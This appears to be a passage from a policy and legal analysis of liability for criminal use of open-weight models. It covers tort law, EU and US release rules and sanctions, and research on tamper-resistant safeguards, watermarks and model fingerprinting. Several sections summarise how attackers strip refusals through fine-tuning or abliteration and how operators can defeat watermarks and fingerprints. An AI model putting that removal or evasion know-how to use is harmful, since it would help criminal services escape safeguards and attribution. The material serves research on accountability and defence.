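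Z.ai would struggle to argue that a criminal's misuse of its model broke the chain of causation. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Altered versions appeared within days. American courts often hold that a crime does not break the chain if the defendant's conduct was negligent because it risked that crime. A developer's better defence is that the criminal had other models to choose from.

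Most victims of criminal AI services would fail on the damage element of a negligence claim, because many states don't allow such claims for purely financial loss between parties who have no contract. The hospital would probably recover neither the ransom nor its lost income, and someone who sent money to a phisher would usually have no case. A patient injured because the attack on the hospital delayed an operation would have a stronger case.

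### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A court can't blame a developer for leaving out a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Several research groups have tried to build models with refusals or gaps in knowledge that an attacker can't easily remove.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearsed the attack during training. They repeatedly copied a model, fine-tuned the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and then adjusted the original so that the attack would work less well next time. The training tried to make this total as small as possible:

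total = *a* × (harmful ability after the simulated attack) + *b* × (ordinary ability lost)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between safety and usefulness. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, though it lost some general ability. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later tested this method and a similar one, and found that small changes, such as shuffling the attacker's training examples or choosing different fine-tuning settings, could defeat the protection.

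Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered material useful for making biological weapons out of the training text for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

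Leaving hacking knowledge out of a model would be hard, because a programmer has to understand a security flaw to fix it. A developer can more easily decide what training to add. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and the model also got better at exploiting them. A court might therefore treat this extra training as better evidence of carelessness than the lack of tamper-proof refusals. Z.ai could answer that defenders need the same skill.

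As another precaution, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing them in 2025. The fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's own risk threshold. A court could now reasonably expect any large developer to run this kind of test, because criminals will use a version of the model without refusals.

### Liability without carelessness

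Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a breach of duty. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that few people do and that remain seriously risky even when done carefully. Running an open-weight model is no longer rare. Z.ai's model page showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

Manufacturers are also strictly liable for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed some product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed because they concerned the design of its app. A victim would argue that model weights are more like the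 app than the book, because people run them rather than read them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers will probably argue over whether this exemption covers a company that gives weights away and sells access to the same model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified version, and a developer would say that abliteration is such a modification.

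Supporters of strict liability can argue that the developer chose to publish, knows the model best and can buy insurance, whereas the victim had no say. Opponents can reply that a developer can't recover the cost of insurance from a free download, so a university or small company would probably stop publishing weights even if it had taken all reasonable care.

### Knowing that some users are criminals

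Someone who helps another person commit a wrong can also be liable for it, but three recent Supreme Court decisions make this rule a poor basis for suing developers.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found that the companies had treated the group like any other user, and that failing to remove it did not amount to taking part in the attack.

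Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The law firm Weil (2025) explains that aiding and abetting requires "culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, and that a seller isn't liable merely for knowing that some buyers will misuse what he sells.

The third case, *Cox v. Sony* (2026), was about copyright. Sony's contractor sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about suspected piracy by its customers, and a jury awarded $1 billion, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026), a provider can now be held liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered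 a service "tailored to infringement".

By these standards, a developer who publishes a general-purpose model, knowing that some people will abuse it, has not aided their crimes. The seller of Luciferus advertises to hackers and so has probably aided theirs.

None of the three decisions rules out a negligence claim against an AI developer. Mexico's suit alleged a failure to take reasonable care, as Celis (2025) notes, but a federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting. Congress has not given AI developers similar protection.

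### Release rules in Europe and the states

A regulator can enforce release rules before anyone is hurt, so it does not have to prove what caused a particular attack. The table lists the main rules for developers.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Open-weight models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model, have a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Exempt from most documentation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
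| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Covered | The same |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and test results, report serious incidents | Covered | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million |

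The EU's open-source exemption is narrow. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model, and it still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, and the EU presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, and they impose their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

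GLM-5.3 probably falls below all these thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is

calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai reported training GLM-5, the first model in the family, on 28.5 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 6.8 × 10^24 operations of training compute. Later training adds to that total, but a model of this design would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 417 trillion to reach California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, and GLM-5.3's hacking ability would be a good reason to do so. The American state laws, by contrast, depend on the compute total.

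The people who alter a model are even less likely to be covered. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GLM-5.3, a third is roughly 2.3 × 10^24 calculations. Anthropic's researchers used 2,200 processor-hours to remove the model's refusals, which is less than 1% of that threshold even if every processor ran at full speed.

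In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor most altered versions of it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. Victims can't claim compensation under it, although a developer's published safety plan could be useful evidence in a negligence case.

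Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to preempt or penalise state AI rules it considers burdensome, according to the law firm DWT (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and DWT expected the states to fight any concrete steps in court.

### The American review and its exemption

The federal government has its own process for reviewing models before release. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause stating that the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. OpenAI then launched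 GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that a company that has seen this happen to a competitor isn't really volunteering. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that the administration acts under secret rules and without clear authority from Congress. It wants developers to be able to challenge restrictions in court.

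The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering those made by American companies, so its effect on Chinese models is uncertain. In mid-October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

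For criminal use, this puts the review in the wrong place. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for models the developer hosts, because the developer can't cut off a user's access to open weights afterwards.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai conducted its own short review of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and published the weights later that month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

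The licence lets anyone change, share and sell the model, with one unusual condition. Companies that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning, and that earn more than $10 billion a year with their affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially, as Blanco explains. The condition covers a large cloud company such as Amazon but not an anonymous seller with one rented server. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the standard MIT licence without that condition, and by September 2 people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model.

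Under a standard of reasonable care, the delay counts in Z.ai's favour. It gave defenders time to prepare, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. But two weeks of work on the model's refusals did little to protect against people who could remove them for a few thousand dollars. A longer delay would have given software makers more time to repair flaws, and criminals can't undo those repairs by editing the weights.

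A US court might accept jurisdiction over an American victim's negligence claim against Z.ai because the company sells subscriptions abroad, at $18 to $168 a month. The model's permissive licence doesn't protect Z.ai from such a claim, since the victim never agreed to it. A victim who won would still have to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017 but don't have to. The victim could try to seize payments from American customers, which might hurt Z.ai's business but wouldn't remove any copies of the model.

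A developer in California could not ignore an American court's liability judgment. The most practical argument against the United States imposing liability alone is that American companies may stop publishing weights while criminals keep using Chinese ones.

Washington has other ways to put pressure on Chinese developers, but most of them limit who may buy from those companies:

- The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the order became public in October, months after its date. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's protest that it was discriminatory.
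- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from ten Chinese companies in the Defense Department. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, compression or merging.

Neither bill had become law by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) reviewed them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Senate's wording treats an altered copy as the original developer's model. But it binds people who buy software for the military, so it wouldn't deter criminals from using a model the Pentagon hasn't approved.

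Zhou also reports that a feared new round of Entity List additions had not happened. The Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. It does not restrict what those companies give away. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says that listing Chinese labs would have effectively cut American companies off from their models, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise.

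Restricting what a developer can buy may be more effective than suing it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that limits on overseas data centres and American companies' efforts to stop others copying their models are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such restrictions would delay the next model criminals could download, but they would also slow Chinese developers' lawful work and would not stop criminals from using GLM-5.3.

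### Sanctioning a file

The US has tried once to sanction published software. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the core parts of a program whose developers had given up the power to change or delete them. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that these parts were not property because nobody could control them or stop others from using them. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

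A court might call downloaded weights property even though Z.ai can't alter or withdraw them, because each copy is on a computer that somebody owns and Z.ai's licence claims rights in the model. The government would still face an obstacle, because the sanctions law exempts most "informational materials". Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

Treasury could sanction Z.ai itself much more easily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open models, according to SiliconANGLE. Americans could then no longer buy Z.ai's subscriptions, and Hugging Face would risk a penalty by hosting the company's official page. Copies of the models uploaded by unrelated people would probably remain legal, so sanctions would do little to stop criminals from using them.

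The Tornado Cash ruling didn't protect the program's creators from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutors based their case on how he ran and profited from the service, as well as on the code.

### Weights as speech

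A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects publication of the weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did.

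The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code, because no person writes the weights and nobody can read an argument in them. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. A rule based on how well a model breaks into computers would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since it concerns what the model does. A rule against models that discuss forbidden subjects would be much easier to challenge.

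A publisher can be liable for damages even for ordinary speech if it intends to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, a concession few AI developers will make.

### Should open weights be exempt?

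Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, defends open release while admitting that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in an open model that a closed company might miss, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. When Hugging Face was broken into, commercial models refused to help its investigators, which supports the argument about defenders. Many signatories also have a financial interest, since open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud.

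MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that they should face the same review as closed ones. One objection is that criminals will strip out the safeguards. He replies that people can also do this to closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is incomplete, because the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt and stop it. His stronger argument is that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous.

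MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. He argues that a ban could work because people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or an American cloud company to run them. But a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues flagged were on other platforms too, and a criminal can rent processors outside the US. Once a model is released, a ban would mostly stop law-abiding companies. Blocking the release itself could work, but only if the developer's own government enforced the ban. MacCarthy therefore wants the US to negotiate with China, and to make access to the American market depend on passing the review.

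The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told critics that his company had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if such tests slowed its open competitors. A rule could limit that advantage by covering only models, of any size, above a measured level of hacking ability, and by requiring developers to test a copy with its refusals removed. Most small developers' models would never reach that level, though GLM-5.3 might well have reached it.

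## Watermarks and fingerprints for tracing models

A hospital that sues an AI developer over a ransomware attack has to show that the developer's model helped write the ransomware. Police investigating Luciferus would want to know whether it runs Qwen, as Sophos suspects. If a company shares an unreleased model with ten partners and it leaks, the company would want to know which partner leaked it.

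Researchers trace text with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a detector can find in a model's output. They identify the model behind a service with fingerprints, which are traits that a model passes on to versions derived from it. To find out who leaked a model, a developer has to give each recipient a slightly different copy. A method that solves one of these problems may be useless for the others. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models whose users weren't trying to hide anything, so police should expect worse results against criminals.

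### Counting green tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed adding a watermark at this point:

1. The software uses the previous token to set a random number generator, whose details the developer can keep secret.
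2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list".
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model chooses green tokens more often than chance would predict.

A reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows how the generator works can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. The detector then calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of all tokens and g is the green share expected by chance. Suppose an email has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked email should have about 50 green tokens. If the detector counts 90, z is about 6.5. With a threshold of 4, the test should wrongly flag only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If someone rewords the email and only 60 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.6, a score that roughly one unmarked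 email in 20 would reach by luck.

In the researchers' own test, which made half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages at that threshold. Its misses were mostly predictable text. After "Barack", a model will almost certainly write "Obama" whether or not the word is green. Computer code also has many places where only one token makes sense, so malware would probably carry a weaker mark than a phishing email. Short texts are also harder to detect because a larger share of their tokens must be green. A 200-token email needs 75 green tokens (38%) to pass the threshold, while a 50-token email needs 25 (50%).

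The false-alarm rate can also be higher than the formula predicts. If a human writer repeats a phrase that happens to be green, each repetition raises the score, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than expected. Even at the predicted rate, an email company that scanned 10 million unmarked messages would flag about 300.

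### Why the operator can switch it off

The software that runs the model adds the watermark, so whoever controls that software controls the watermark. For a wrapper around a commercial model, that is the model's provider. If OpenAI or xAI marked its output this way, the operator of a wrapper could not turn the watermark off, but could try to remove it by rewording the text. If a victim handed over a marked phishing email, the provider could confirm that its model wrote it and search its records for the account.

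The operator of a self-hosted service runs his own software, so he can avoid a watermark by using a program that doesn't add one. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that anyone who has the weights can produce unmarked text by drawing tokens from the model's original probabilities.

### Watermarks built into the weights

A developer can get around this by changing the weights so that the model itself favours certain tokens. One way is to train a copy of the model to imitate a watermarked version, which is a form of distillation. Another, called GaussMark, is to add small random numbers to some of the weights and later test text for their effect.

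The mark then has to survive the changes people make to the model after release. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, a paper from ETH Zurich, marked a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, changed it in various ways and tested 100 texts of about 200 tokens after each change. The table shows how many of those texts the detector still caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the model | Distilled green-list mark | GaussMark |
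|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compressing a model barely weakens its watermark, which is encouraging because many people compress models to run them at home. Fine-tuning does much more damage, though how much depends on the method. With a cheaper method that trains only a small add-on, 2,500 steps of training left the distilled watermark detectable in 52% of texts when the training data was web text, and in 99% when it was mathematics. An operator who fine-tunes on a modest budget might therefore leave much of the watermark in place by accident.

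Newer methods have fixed some of these weaknesses. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated merges while training the watermark into the model. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

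In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) watermarked models by changing only the last layer, which converts a model's internal calculations into a score for each token. They designed the mark to favour the same tokens in passages with similar meanings, so that it would survive rewording. After another model paraphrased the text, their detector still caught 91% of passages from Llama 2 and 79% from a Mistral model, compared with about 60% for the distilled mark. They also fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, as developers do to turn a base model into a chatbot. The detector still caught 100% of continuations of news articles but only 70% of answers to instructions, which are what a criminal chatbot's customers ask for.

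The ETH Zurich table does not include abliteration. The mark might well survive it, since abliteration is meant to alter little besides refusals, but someone would have to test this.

Even a durable mark would come too late for many models. OpenStamp doesn't work if the original weights are already public, and nobody can add a new watermark to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. A developer would have to mark each new model before release, but might not want to because the mark might slightly reduce quality and could give the hospital's lawyers the evidence of causation they lack. A law could require marks, but a developer in another country might ignore it.

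A watermark in a model's weights gives investigators less information than one added by a commercial provider. It can show that a phishing email came from a particular model, but thousands of people may have copies of that model, and the developer has no account records to search.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require marks on AI-generated content, mainly to stop people from mistaking it for authentic content. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, and requires visible labels on deepfakes. These transparency duties apply from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice, published that June, is voluntary. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026),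 Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to show they comply.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It covers publicly accessible AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the services generate, and offer users a visible one. They must also provide a free detection tool.

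Most of these labelling duties don't apply to criminal AI services. Kriminal claims about 2,300 active users, far below California's threshold. California's duties also don't cover text, so they wouldn't apply to phishing emails or malware. The EU duties do cover text, but a seller who already risks prison for supplying malware has little reason to worry about a missing label. Labelling a phishing email as AI-generated would also make it less likely to fool anyone.

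The laws may have more effect on the companies that distribute models. From January 1, 2027, a website that offers model weights to Californians must not knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. This could give Hugging Face a reason to remove image generators altered to omit the hidden mark. The word "knowingly" weakens the duty, because a site that never tests its models can say it didn't know. The duty probably doesn't cover text-only models.

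### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make a model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint before release, usually by training it to give a fixed, strange reply to a few secret questions. If an unknown service gives the same replies, it is almost certainly running that model. This is a better test than asking a chatbot which model it runs on, because the operator can instruct it to give a false answer.

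These secret replies are fragile. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning, compression or a different hidden instruction often made them disappear. The operator can also block questions and answers that look like gibberish. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), however, reports that most of its own planted fingerprints survived both compression and fine-tuning on two sets of examples.

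Instead of secret questions, the ETH Zurich researchers used a whole language, training a model to apply a green-list watermark only when it answers in French. The investigator asks up to 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers together and calculates z for the whole text. A weak pattern becomes clear when the text is long enough. A single 200-token answer with 60 green tokens gives a z of 1.6, but 100 such answers, with 6,000 green tokens out of 20,000, give about 16. The researchers detected the fingerprint in all 25 ordinary ways of deploying the model they tried, and despite five deliberate attempts to defeat it.

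A French-speaking customer would unknowingly get marked text, but an English phishing email would carry no mark. The method therefore identifies the service but does not trace its output. It also works only if the developer planted the fingerprint, and there is no public evidence that Alibaba has done so in Qwen.

### Testing a model that nobody marked

Investigators can also look for traits that a model has naturally, as the Malla researchers did in 2023. Later methods require only asking the service questions, so an investigator only has to pay for a subscription.

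*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The researchers gave both models the same random openings and counted how often they chose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers also compared the suspect model with a set of control models. If it agreed with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control, they concluded that it was derived from that parent. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships among more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

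The accuracy of reported matches depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported matches were correct on a set of general-purpose models, and less than 10% on a more varied set. A medical or coding model resembles others in its field, so comparing it only with general models makes an ordinary resemblance look like descent. An investigator testing a malware chatbot would need other coding models as controls.

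*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. For each source model, it selected 40 questions that the model consistently got wrong in a way an unrelated model rarely did. A teacher might catch a student copying in the same way, by looking for shared unusual mistakes. A version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba developed separately, matched on only ten.

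Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones. It identified 93.5% in a further test that varied the hidden instructions and other settings, which matters because criminal services nearly always add their own instructions. Checking a suspect model took about 38 seconds.

Four older methods caught only 7% to 19% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. One of them, from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), had beaten several rivals in that paper's own test of about 700 suspect models. Much of the gap came from how the researchers presented the questions. When they used the same plain format for every model, the best older method caught 82%. Results from one benchmark evidently don't carry over well to another, and Stemma's may not either.

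Stemma has two gaps that matter for criminal services. The largest models in its test had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the 120 billion that Luciferus claims. Stemma also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the test. An operator who knew about it could tell the chatbot to refuse multiple-choice questions, or fine-tune it to answer them differently. Most sellers of $35 subscriptions probably wouldn't take these steps until a fingerprint had helped convict someone.

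### What a match is worth

A test with few errors can still produce many wrong matches if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 services, of which 20 run a particular model. A test with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, close to Stemma's results, finds 18 of the 20. It also wrongly flags about 10 of the other 980. The investigators get about 28 matches, of which 18, or roughly 64%, are right. The general formula is

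share of matches that are right = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

where p is the share of services that run the model, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If only one service in 1,000 ran the model, about 8% of matches would be right.

The test is much more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect a particular model. If Sophos's low-confidence guess about Luciferus has an even chance of being correct, p is 0.5 instead of 0.02, and a match with the right Qwen model would raise the probability to about 99%. But Qwen is a large family, and an investigator who doesn't know which one to test might try dozens. Comparing one service with 50 unrelated models at a 1% false-alarm rate gives about a 40% chance of at least one wrong match, if the errors are independent.

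Repeating the test with a different method would remove many wrong matches, though fewer than multiplying the two methods' error rates suggests. Two models trained on similar data may share patterns that cause both methods to make the same wrong match.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods for tracing a model's source often pick the most similar model from a list of candidates, or use a threshold chosen by trial. A method that always picks the closest candidate will name the wrong model if the true source isn't on the list. The paper instead proposes statistical guarantees for a set of possible sources, which would suit an investigator who can follow up several leads.

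### Finding who leaked a copy

Fingerprints that identify a model can't show who leaked it, because every copy has the same fingerprint. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it was on BitTorrent within days. Mistral blamed a later leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers".

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to give each recipient a different copy without training a new model each time. Many large models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The developer trains a set of small add-ons, each of which makes the model choose particular experts when the input contains a secret phrase. Each recipient gets a code, such as 31020501, and the developer merges the matching add-ons into that recipient's copy.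 For an eight-digit code with six possible values per digit, the developer needs to train only 48 add-ons.

If a copy leaks, the developer enters the secret phrases and reads the code. The researchers identified the recipient with up to 100% accuracy when they had the weights, and at least 98.8% when they could only examine the model's output. The 98.8% figure relies on seeing the probabilities of possible next tokens, which a criminal chatbot might not show. The researchers also designed the codes so that recipients can't easily hide by averaging their copies, unless too many cooperate.

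This could deter leaks when a developer gives partners copies before a public release. It can't help with an ordinary download from Hugging Face, where everyone gets the same file and the developer doesn't control who takes it.

It also does not show who removed a model's refusals. If police seize a server, they can more simply compute a hash of the model file, a short code that in practice is unique to the file's exact contents, and compare it with the hashes of models on public repositories. A match would show which uploaded version the operator had downloaded. If the operator had changed the file at all, the hash would differ, and an expert would have to compare the models' weights directly.

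### From lead to evidence

A fingerprint is most useful early in an investigation, when a wrong match might waste only a few days. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that one service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. An investigator who got that result from a criminal chatbot would look for the server or hosting company instead of contacting OpenAI. Sometimes there is an easier way to trace the source, as when Kriminal's own website exposed its list of suppliers.

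Fingerprints could also link services that look separate. If five services all matched the same rare, privately fine-tuned model, they might share an operator or a supplier. Matches with an unmodified Qwen model would be very weak evidence of a link, because anyone can download it.

A court would want more, because American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by asking whether others have tested the method, what its error rate is and whether specialists accept it. The prosecution could cite Stemma's 1% false-alarm rate, but that figure is based on about seven mistakes in 672 unrelated pairs of public models. A defence lawyer would point out that nobody knows the rate for criminal services. Zhang and colleagues write that Stemma should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

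Results from a green-list watermark detector are easier to defend than results from OpenStamp. A green-list detector gives a z-score with a predicted false-alarm rate, which an expert can check by running the detector on human writing. OpenStamp's score compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked versions of a model. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this score has no universal false-alarm rate, because its usual value depends on who or what wrote the text.

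*KBF* (2026), which tests whether resellers supply the model they advertise, says a failed match shows only that the service was inconsistent with the official version under the conditions tested. The operator may have changed the settings or may switch between models from day to day. Investigators should therefore record the date, the exact questions and full answers, and repeat the test.

The best evidence is the model's weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that tests of a model's answers alone are less reliable than tests of its weights. Liu and colleagues likewise expect a developer to rely mainly on weights obtained by court order or other legitimate means, and to use the model's output as supporting evidence. Police who have seized the server can examine the weights directly, along with the operator's files and messages.

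By then, the model's identity may hardly matter to a criminal case, which depends on what the operator sold and intended. It matters more in the hospital's suit against the developer, where a seized server containing the customer's prompts and the model's answers would be far better evidence than a statistical match.
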